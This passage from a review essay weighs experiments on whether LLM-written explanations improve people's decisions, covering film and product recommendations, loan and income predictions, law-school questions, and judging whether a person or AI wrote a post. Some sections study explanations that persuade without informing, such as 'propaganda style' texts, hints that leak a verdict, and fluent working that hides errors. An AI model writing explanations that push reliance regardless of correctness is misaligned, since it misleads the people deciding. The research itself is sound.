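Netflix tested recommendations with and without explanations in a five-week trial on its mobile app, involving tens of millions of members. It used the explanations that Kong and colleagues screened with their automatic judges. If an explanation failed the screening, the language model that wrote it could revise it up to three times. If it still failed, the title appeared without an explanation. The recommender picked the titles before the model wrote the explanations, so the text played no part in picking them.

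Members who saw explanations shifted their viewing towards titles they had not watched before, and more of their browsing sessions ended in playing something, compared with members who saw none. This is better evidence than SK Telecom's that the text itself can change what people do. But we can't use it to estimate how much of SK Telecom's increase came from the reasons, because the two companies tested different services and measured different outcomes.

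Netflix benefits when members find something to play. Whether the members benefited too depends on whether they enjoyed it.

### When a changed choice is a gain

An increase in clicks or plays can show that a reason persuaded people, but not that it left them better off, because the same increase can occur when they end up worse off.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 viewers watch *A Quiet Place* when they see only the title, and 148 out of 1,000 watch it when they also see a reason. If the extra 48 people would otherwise have watched something they'd rate 3.8 stars, and they give *A Quiet Place* 4.3, the reason has helped them. If they give it 3.2, the reason has led them to a film they liked less. The service would record 1.48 times as many plays in both cases.

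The experiment with three films gives a rough check on whether explanations helped people choose, because the researchers had predicted which film would suit each person best. When they gave the film from the bottom third a more positive explanation, its share of choices rose from 32% to 38%, while the share for the film from the top third fell from 40% to 36%. When they gave the bottom film a more negative explanation, its share fell to 21% and the top film's rose to 50%. If the predictions were right, people chose better after the negative change and worse after the positive one. The predictions were a loose guide, since people who saw no explanations chose the top film only 43% of the time, and nobody watched any of the films. But the result supports the advice Balog and colleagues take from Bilgic and Mooney, that an explanation should help people make an informed judgement instead of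 selling them the item.

A reason can also help someone decide against a recommendation. One man interviewed by Feng and colleagues said the recommended films did not interest him and that he felt he "understood the movies weren't for me". His answers would count against the explanations if they were judged by willingness to watch, even though they may have helped him avoid a film he wouldn't have enjoyed.

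For coffee and hotels, it is harder to say what would count as being better served. All four products met the person's main wishes, so participants probably gave up little by switching to a sustainable one. They were equally satisfied with their choice in every group, though they were asked before drinking the coffee or staying at the hotel. People who care about the environment may well be glad that someone pointed out the packaging. Halimeh and colleagues adjusted their results for how much participants valued protecting nature, but that does not show whether the wording mainly influenced people who held those values. If it did, the reasons helped people act on their own priorities, whereas if it influenced everyone equally, they served the priorities of whoever wrote the instructions. Some people would welcome that for the sake of the planet, but it is a different benefit from helping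 the customer.

For films, even the gap between ratings before and after watching doesn't show whether people would have been happier with another film. A service could test whether reasons help by showing reasons to a randomly chosen group of viewers and later asking all viewers how much they enjoyed whatever they watched that evening. The survey should include people who rejected the recommendation, since steering someone away from a bad film is also a benefit. The reasons helped if viewers who saw them enjoyed what they watched more on average, but if those viewers only pressed play more often, the service may be the only one that benefited.

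## Predictions about people: more reliance without more accuracy

Reasons can change which film, coffee or hotel people choose, but such choices have no correct answer. Some predictions about people, such as whether a student will pass a course, do have one, so researchers can measure decision accuracy directly. Most research on written explanations of such predictions has measured something easier, such as whether people find the text clear and convincing.

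### Prose against charts and highlighted words

Data scientists often explain a prediction with SHAP, a method that scores how far each input pushed the prediction up or down. A SHAP chart for a rejected loan applicant might show that an overdrawn account counted heavily against them. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 turn these scores into stories of at most eight sentences.

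Sixty-six lay people read such stories and judged whether each was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction. They said yes 93.2% of the time. They didn't see the charts, so this figure doesn't show that stories are more convincing than charts. The published example also told readers that the model's prediction had been correct, so they didn't have to decide that themselves.

Thirty-six data scientists, who did see the charts, found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time. Only 38.9% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to make a general audience more confident. Five complained that the stories went beyond the facts. In the paper's sample loan story, the applicant lives in "their own house", although the accompanying table lists the home as rented.

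Another survey tested understanding. Sixty-eight people played a bank employee and answered four questions, each once with a story and once with a chart.

| Task | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of why the model gave its assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changing two features would affect the model's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
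| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The large gain on the first task is less surprising given that GPT-4 was told to end every story with a summary. The gain on the second task is less certain, because its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Every question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from the applicants' cases.

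On the last task, people agreed with the model equally often with both formats. Martens and colleagues compared people's decisions with the model's, not with whether the applicants repaid their loans, so agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and the 56% who disagreed with the model may have decided well or badly.

Prose won more clearly in a test on fake product reviews in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes, then added the cues they mentioned to ChatGPT's instructions. For one review, ChatGPT noted that the writer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The competing explanation coloured the words that had most influenced a separate classifier, without any reason why they mattered.

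The 166 participants saw both explanations side by side for six reviews. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlighting was much better) to 2 (prose was much better).

| Quality | Mean preference for prose |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The statistical tests treated all 996 evaluations as independent, although each person made six. The preference still holds, because even if each person had given the same answers for all six reviews, the smallest of these means would be more than eight standard errors from zero.

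Correlations among the first five qualities in the table ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, so people seem to have expressed one general preference five times. "Decision support" meant that people felt an explanation had helped them make a better decision and made them more confident. Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether people's decisions were correct, which they leave to future work. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so anyone who believed every explanation would have been right every time.

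### An experiment with right and wrong predictions

Neither study measured decision accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, using two public datasets. In one, participants decided whether an adult in the United States earned more than $108,000 a year (equivalent to $50,000 in 1994). In the other, they decided whether a secondary school student had passed a course. Each case was a short table of facts, such as age, occupation and hours worked for the adults, or study time, absences and past failures for the students.

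OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions. In the cases the researchers sampled, it was right 67% to 69% of the time about students and 72% to 76% of the time about incomes, depending on the prompt. The 320 participants, recruited on Prolific, each worked with one dataset and saw one of four versions, with 40 people in each of the eight resulting groups:

- **Prediction alone:** the answer, such as "Pass", with no reasons.
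- **Neutral:** the answer, followed by an explanation with no instructions about style.
- **Persuasive:** the answer and a brief explanation in a persuasive style.
- **Extremely persuasive:** the answer and an explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The explanations used much the same facts in very different tones. For one 17-year-old student, the neutral version cited good attendance, no failed classes and plans for university. The extreme version made the same points and then called any doubt "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". For the income question, the extreme version described a part-time executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

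Marusich and colleagues used only cases where all three prompts produced the same prediction, so the groups received the same advice and only the accompanying text differed. The three kinds of explanation were also fairly similar in average length and reading difficulty.

After six practice cases, each person judged 20 more, ten with each outcome. The explanation appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they were right.

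Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often, make their decisions less accurate, and weaken the link between their confidence and accuracy.

### What changed and what did not

The table separates the planned analyses from the exploratory ones, which the researchers added to make sense of the planned results. Exploratory findings are weaker evidence because researchers who look at data in many ways will find some patterns by chance.

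| Measure | Type of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Planned | No significant difference between versions (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance | Planned | Versions differed (p = 0.03) |
| Link between confidence and accuracy | Planned | No evidence that the version mattered |
| Reliance on right and wrong predictions | Exploratory | With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones |
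| Response time | Exploratory | Versions differed (p = 0.03), with the extreme version much the slowest |
| Share of people more accurate than the AI | Exploratory | 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% neutral, 22.5% persuasive, 23.8% extreme (not significant) |

In follow-up comparisons, people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The difference for persuasive explanations was not significant (p just under 0.09), and reliance was lower still with the extreme version. Neutral explanations therefore raised reliance most, although the researchers had expected it to rise with each step in persuasiveness. They suggest that participants found the extreme texts unconvincing.

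The experiment can't show why the neutral text raised reliance. People may have weighed its arguments, or followed the AI more readily simply because it gave reasons. A placebo group would have helped separate these possibilities.

Explanations seem to raise confidence in some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% of the time after also seeing an explanation, but they became more confident. Marusich and colleagues instead tested whether people were right more often when they felt more confident. They were, especially when predicting incomes, but explanations made no clear difference to this pattern.

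The response times understate how long the explanations took, because timing started only when the whole text was on the screen. The programmed delays averaged about a sixteenth of a second per word, so a 160-word explanation took about ten seconds to appear. People who read the extreme version were slow to answer even after that wait.

### How reliance can rise while accuracy stands still

Participants followed a mostly correct AI more often, but whether they were also right more often depends on which predictions they followed. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 predictions and gets 700 of them right. The percentages below are invented to show the effect.

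| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right predictions followed | 80% | 85% |
| Share of wrong predictions followed | 55% | 67% |
| Right predictions followed | 560 | 595 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 165 | 201 |
| Reliance | 725 / 1,000 = 72.5% | 796 / 1,000 = 79.6% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 135 | 99 |
| Correct decisions | 560 + 135 = 695 | 595 + 99 = 694 |
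| Accuracy | 69.5% | 69.4% |

Since each question has only two answers, a person who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. With explanations, people accept 35 more right predictions but also 36 more wrong ones. Reliance rises by seven percentage points, while accuracy hardly moves. For any AI that is right 70% of the time, the change is:

change in accuracy = 0.7 × change in following right predictions − 0.3 × change in following wrong ones

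Here the change in accuracy is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.1 points. The increase in following wrong predictions has to be more than twice the increase in following right ones to cancel the benefit. If both had risen by seven points, accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 7 = 2.8 points without any improvement in judgement.

Somebody who accepted all 1,000 predictions without reading them would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than either group in the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so accepting every prediction doesn't qualify. In the invented example, the gap between how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones shrinks from 25 points to 18. This means they judge the predictions less well, which the accuracy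 figures don't show.

An experiment on used cars produced something close to the 2.8-point case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw written explanations. Separately, some saw the AI's conclusions from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, along with its overall verdict.

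| What the researchers added | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | Up 2.9 points |
| Separate conclusions from photos and specifications | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | Up 2.2 points (not significant) |

Written explanations raised accuracy significantly in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025). They did not significantly change how often people followed wrong advice, but the test also found no detectable difference between their effects on following right and wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the gain as better error detection. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same increase in reliance would have lowered accuracy.

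The separate conclusions had their effect only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, but they overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement looked like confirmation but wasn't evidence that the advice was correct.

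### How large an effect could the study miss?

Explanations may have affected accuracy despite the p-value of 0.44. In the car experiment, participants' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. If scores varied about as much in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, comparing two versions with 80 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about five points. A true difference of 2.8 points would reach significance only about one time in three.

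The null result therefore makes a large benefit or a large harm unlikely, but it is consistent with both the invented example, where accuracy stays flat, and an equal rise in following right and wrong predictions, where accuracy improves a little. The exploratory results lean towards the flat case, since reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. But Marusich and colleagues report no significance test for this pattern, and each participant saw only about six wrong predictions, or about 480 in total for each version. If following rose by 12 points for wrong predictions and 5 for right ones, the seven-point gap between the two increases would have a margin of error of about seven points.

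Earlier research would suggest small effects. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared an AI's prediction alone with the same kind of prediction plus an explanation. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about one percentage point if scores were as spread out as in the car experiment. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the estimate was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

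An experiment would need about 1,900 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations. Marusich and colleagues had 80, so their result is consistent with Haag's average. The average may differ for prose, because most of the explanations Haag examined listed influential features, described changes that would reverse the prediction, or showed similar cases.

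In most practical settings, a one-point gain might not justify the extra time people spend reading explanations. It could still matter to a service that handles millions of cases, provided the explanations did not also make people miss the most harmful errors.

### A familiar table, lay judges and instant feedback

The explanations had little chance to improve anyone's judgement because they added almost nothing to the facts in the table. GPT-4o received the same facts that participants could see. It could add general knowledge, such as that managers tend to earn more, but most adults already know that. The explanations also supported the prediction even when the facts were mixed. The neutral explanation for the part-time executive mentioned that she worked only 28 hours a week, then offset this with the bonuses and stock options that executives often receive. This gave readers a reason to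 discount her short hours, which were the best evidence against the prediction.

The explanation for the fake review pointed readers to a contradiction about birthday and Christmas presents, which they could check and might have overlooked. It could plausibly have helped them decide, but nobody tested whether it did. Explanations have improved decisions in some other tasks, including one that involved picking mushrooms, so the result for incomes and grades may not hold when an explanation points to something people can verify. Showing people how uncertain a prediction is may also help. In earlier research, some of the same researchers found that people made better decisions when they saw this uncertainty than when they saw only the prediction.

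Participants were also members of the public, not people who assess incomes or students for a living. A teacher may know that the model gives too little weight to a particular pattern of absences. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared crowd workers with tutors on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and they saw only its label, crowd workers made the wrong decision 75.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for tutors. When the suggestion came with written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. Professional experience may therefore protect people from bad advice only when it comes without a well-written argument, although a non-significant difference is weak evidence for this.

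GPT-4o was already an older model when the study appeared. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the texts on automatic measures of sentiment and persuasive language. The differences between neutral, persuasive and extreme versions followed much the same pattern across models, and the researchers doubt that newer models would change their main findings. But these measures only describe wording, so they can't show whether a newer model would choose more informative facts or be more persuasive.

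The feedback after every case may have mattered more than the choice of model. Someone who reads that a student is certain to pass, and learns seconds later that the student failed, has reason to trust the next explanation less. Participants would have seen about eight wrong predictions over 26 cases, including practice. This may have limited the influence of the extreme texts and helped people who saw only predictions work out when to doubt them. By contrast, a teacher who receives a prediction in September may not learn the result until June, and may have forgotten the explanation by then.

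## Two tasks in which explanations changed accuracy

When an AI predicted incomes and grades, written explanations made no detectable difference to people's accuracy. In two other experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the text people read. One used law-school admission questions, and the other asked people to judge whether a person or a language model had written each post.

### Law-school questions

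Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, used ten questions in the style of the Law School Admission Test, which tests verbal reasoning, each with four possible answers. In an invented example, a café added live music in May and its sales rose in June, so the music must have brought in customers. The reader has to pick the fact that most weakens this argument, such as that a rival café next door closed at the end of May.

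OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 supplied the recommended answers. The researchers chose ten questions, six that it answered correctly and four that it got wrong, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would score 60%. They divided 80 participants into four groups of 20. One group saw only the recommended answer. The other three also saw, respectively, ChatGPT-5's explanation, an explanation from human experts, and the probability ChatGPT-5 gave to each option. Participants earned 10 shekels for every correct answer, with a guaranteed minimum of 20 shekels.

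| Shown with the recommended answer | Accuracy | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations corrected | Clarity rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.70 |
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | Not reported |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.74 |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and only they did better than ChatGPT-5 by itself. Their lead over people who saw just the recommendation has two parts:

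gain = 0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8 = 24 points

The 16 points came from people following correct recommendations more often, which a persuasive text could cause without improving their judgement. The other 8 points are harder to attribute to persuasion, because people had to reject ChatGPT-5's answer and find the correct one among the remaining three.

The evidence for those 8 points is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. Each group made 80 judgements about wrong recommendations, all on the same four questions. People corrected the recommendation in 38 of the 80 judgements with ChatGPT-5's explanations and in 22 without them. One question with an obviously bad explanation could account for most of that difference. The paper also gives identical test results for accuracy and for corrections, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

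In this experiment, participants' ratings agreed with their accuracy. They gave ChatGPT-5's explanations the highest scores for clarity, understanding and trust, although the differences in trust were not significant. Ratings and accuracy matched less closely in the other groups, where participants reported more trust with probabilities (4.00) than with expert explanations (3.80) but answered more questions correctly with the expert explanations.

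### Picture puzzles, where probabilities did best

Cohen and colleagues also used puzzles in which people choose which of eight options completes a three-by-three grid of shapes. A hundred people each solved ten puzzles. The recommended answers were again right six times out of ten.

| Support | Accuracy | Wrong recommendations corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% |
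| Recommendation and written explanation | 57.0% | 16.2% |
| Recommendation alone | 53.5% | Not stated |
| No AI | 24.6% | Not applicable |

A fifth group saw a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the AI, and scored 55.0%. Participants therefore scored highest when they saw probabilities. The researchers also calculated that the score would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next, and the person had decided the rest.

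Besides receiving different support, the groups saw answers from different AIs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet for people with written explanations, and a network trained on such puzzles for people with probabilities. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. The low rate of corrections among people with written explanations could therefore be because the right answers to their puzzles were hard to find.

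A smaller experiment with 27 people avoids this problem because each person answered the same puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, either written or a heatmap. Adding the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but did not make them more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that confidence, trust and clarity ratings predict performance poorly. The 27-person experiment supports this for confidence. In the two larger experiments, however, the type of support with the highest ratings also produced the highest accuracy. On the puzzles, that was the probabilities.

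### Can the reader check the explanation?

The results may differ between the two tasks because people can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the argument itself. If an AI recommends "the café's musicians play for free" as the fact that weakens the café argument, it has to explain how free musicians cast doubt on the music's effect, and a careful reader can see that they don't. Readers can't check an explanation of an income prediction this way, because a table of facts about a part-time executive doesn't show what she earns.

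Fok and Weld (2023) build a general theory on this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says that a way out exists, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze, but if the AI also draws a path, the person can check it by following it. If the path fails, the AI's argument is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

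Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the pair did not outperform both the person and the AI alone. In the remaining three it did, but people did about as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and deciding whether an explanation "lets people verify" an answer requires some judgement.

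One of those last three results comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave about 100 people per group 20 law-school questions and an AI that was right 65% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and overall they did no better than showing the AI's confidence. Only 2% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used the explanations to check the AI. Evidently, posing a problem in words is not enough to make an explanation checkable, or at least to make people check it.

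The wording of the explanations may matter more. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the earlier experiment by Bansal's team. For the correct answers, a member of that team had shortened explanations from a preparation book to at most two sentences. The book had no explanations for the wrong options, so the team wrote a logical argument supporting each one. When the recommendation was wrong, people in the expert group therefore read an argument written to make it look right.

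The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 different instructions, asking it to describe each of the four options in one or two sentences and say how each related to the argument. They showed participants its explanations unedited. Participants therefore probably read something about the correct option even when ChatGPT-5 had recommended another. That would make its mistakes easier to correct, since participants could compare the options instead of only looking for a flaw in the recommended one.

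Fok and Weld had predicted something similar for mazes. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, they expect that showing a path to the recommended exit won't help much, but showing the shortest paths to all three will. Picking the fact that most weakens an argument also requires comparing the options.

Cohen and colleagues suggest instead that written explanations suit verbal problems because both use language, whereas people have to translate a written explanation of a picture puzzle back into shapes. The results fit this account too. The two tasks also used different models and instructions, with Claude explaining only the option it selected as best. The experiments therefore don't test whether checking caused the gain. One test would keep the questions and recommendations the same, and vary whether the explanation covers one option or all four and whether it gives steps or only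 a confident summary.

Experiments on other tasks give the idea some support. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used science and mathematics problems that participants mostly couldn't solve, with an AI that was right half the time. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
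| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only arguments on both sides clearly moved the two figures in the desired directions, but each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. People also rated the one-sided arguments helpful more often (83.0% vs. 72.4%).

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that when people verified AI-generated answers about a document, model-written explanations made them rely on the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. In the same study, passages retrieved from the document gave people evidence they could check directly and were a good compromise between speed and accuracy. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people verified a model's reasoning faster and more accurately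 in interactive formats than in ordinary text.

A checkable explanation helps little when people can already check the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the model's working and 80.9% with it. The difference is too small to show that the working lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped, even though mathematics is about as checkable as any subject.

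### Training a model on people's decisions

ChatGPT-5's explanations happened to be associated with better decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such explanations. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post.

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 posts that people had written on Reddit before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarised each one and wrote a new post of similar length from the summary. Readers saw a post with two to six hints, each beginning "Look for" and naming features such as informal phrases or evenly balanced sentences. The hints never included a verdict on whether a person or AI wrote the post, because the researchers wanted readers to go back to the post and decide for themselves.

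The method has three steps:

1. **Collect decisions.** Three leading models wrote hints for 2,712 posts, and 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions. They were right 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.
2. **Build a simulator.** The researchers trained five small networks to predict, from a post and its hints, how likely a reader was to answer "AI". On new posts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions. A version that saw only the posts predicted 60.8%, so the hints carried real information about how people would decide.
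3. **Train the writer.** The language model Qwen 3.6 wrote eight sets of hints for each new post. The simulator estimated how many readers would decide correctly with each set, and reinforcement learning made Qwen more likely to write hints like the best of the eight.

If q is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader decides correctly, the reward is:

reward = 1 + ln(q), with a minimum of −5

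A hint scores 0.64 if it would lead 70% of readers to the right answer, −0.20 if it would lead 30% there, and −2.00 if it would lead only 5% there. The logarithm penalizes badly misleading hints especially heavily. Small additional penalties discouraged long hints and kept Qwen from drifting too far from its original behavior.

The hints were meant to help a person, although a program stood in for that person during training. This reward did not depend on whether anyone liked the hints. It also differed from the reward for RecPIE, the Google Maps system, which measured how much a reason helped a recommender's predictions.

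### A judge that favoured less helpful hints

For comparison, Shu and colleagues trained another version of Qwen on preferences. An LLM judge, also Qwen 3.6, read each post with two sets of hints and chose the set that better captured the signs of AI or human writing. The judge considered clarity, relevance and usefulness, among other things, but its instructions left out who had written the post.

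The researchers then used word lists to sort the hints. Words such as "typo" and "awkward" pointed to a human author, and words such as "polished" and "balanced" pointed to an AI. For AI-written posts, 83.6% of the judge's choices focused on human-associated features. When volunteers saw these hints with an AI-written post, they were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% when the hints focused on AI-associated features.

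This 28-point gap is a correlation. Some AI-written posts probably sound more artificial than others. Those posts would attract more hints about polished writing, and would also be easier to recognise without hints. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of the posts. Their data might allow a better comparison, because every post had two sets of hints. Where the two sets pointed in opposite directions, the researchers could compare readers of the same post.

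It is also unclear how far the judge's taste differed from the hints on offer. Volunteers recognised 41.2% of all AI-written posts. If every set of hints belonged to one of the two groups, the share of decisions made with AI-focused hints would be:

(41.2 − 37.3) / (65.3 − 37.3) = 0.14

The judge chose AI-focused hints at most 16.4% of the time, which by this count roughly matched their share of the available hints. A separate count found AI-associated words in 52.8% of the hints for AI-written posts, which would mean that the judge mostly passed over AI-focused hints. Shu and colleagues favour the second reading and say that the judge amplified an existing imbalance. The two counts may define AI-focused hints differently. On either reading, the judge did little to correct hints that pointed readers the wrong way.

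### Results with new participants

The stronger evidence comes from a randomised experiment in which 693 new people made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen. The table shows estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| What training rewarded | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
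| Correct decisions, predicted from human data | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a language model's data | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Qwen's own correct verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| The LLM judge's preference | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The system trained on human decisions did significantly better than each of the others. The second row shows how much the human data contributed, because the researchers used the same method but replaced the volunteers with Qwen. Qwen identified 76.4% of the posts correctly, so its decisions contained little information about which hints mislead people who can't identify the posts themselves.

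The third row shows that a model can become good at a task without becoming good at explaining it. That version of Qwen wrote hints and then gave its own verdict. Its verdicts were right on 85.7% of test posts, but people who read its hints were right 54.6% of the time.

Random assignment makes these results better evidence of cause than the gap between the two kinds of hints, but the four groups were uneven in size. They had 230, 136, 119 and 208 people, in the order of the table. Equal random assignment would give about 173 each and would almost never produce differences this large. The website may have assigned people with unequal probabilities, which would not be a problem. But if more people gave up in some groups than in others, those who remained might not be comparable.

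No group read the posts without hints, so the experiment can't show how much even the best hints helped. The best hints may have raised accuracy twelve points above what people could do alone, or the other hints may have lowered it.

### Help with judging, or a hidden verdict?

The best hints may have worked by revealing the answer. In one AI-written post, a supposed student struggling with a computing project wrote "my scholarship depends on my grades". The system trained on human decisions listed this phrase under "emotionally calibrated appeals tied to credibility". The system trained on the judge's preferences cited it as a specific personal detail and also gave a hint about emotional authenticity.

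A reader can confirm that the phrase is in the post but can't check whether it is calculated or sincere, so the adjective makes that judgment for them. In the law-school questions, a reader could at least test whether a step followed from the argument. Training on decisions rewards any wording that leads people to the right answer, even a verdict presented as a description, because the simulator only estimates what people will choose.

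An explanation that only conveys the model's verdict would still help people when the model is right, but persuasive wording could mislead them more effectively when it is wrong. Shu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for posts that the model misread, so their results can't show whether readers learned to recognise AI writing or followed the model's opinion. A group that saw only the word "AI" or "human" would help to settle this, as would a later test without hints, since people who had learned something should still do better.

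### What this says about training on preferences

In this task, hints trained on an LLM judge's preferences left people about as accurate as guessing, while hints trained on human decisions did not. This is good evidence that a judge's approval is a poor substitute for data on what people decide, but weaker evidence about preferences in general.

The preferences between hints came from Qwen, not from people. Shu and colleagues used a model because earlier research had found that training on AI preferences was comparable to training on human ones. In the film study, however, even the best LLM judge matched people's average ratings only moderately. Training on preferences also used a different algorithm from the winning method and learned only from existing pairs of hints. Qwen didn't know who had written the posts, whereas the winning method rewarded hints according to the true author. A closer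 comparison would use preferences from people who knew the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3.1, through its stages of training and had other language models judge its answers to school mathematics problems. These raters accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. Reading Tulu's working led them to catch 71.7% of these errors before preference training and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the working more fluent, which removed clues that something was wrong.

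The raters were models, and the wrong answers differed before and after training, so some of the drop may come from harder errors. Zhu and colleagues also found that simplifying the language or adding a step-by-step layout didn't reliably help raters judge the answers. Raters did better in mathematics when they were shown where the working disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. They did better on factual questions when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Both methods gave raters information missing from the original explanation.
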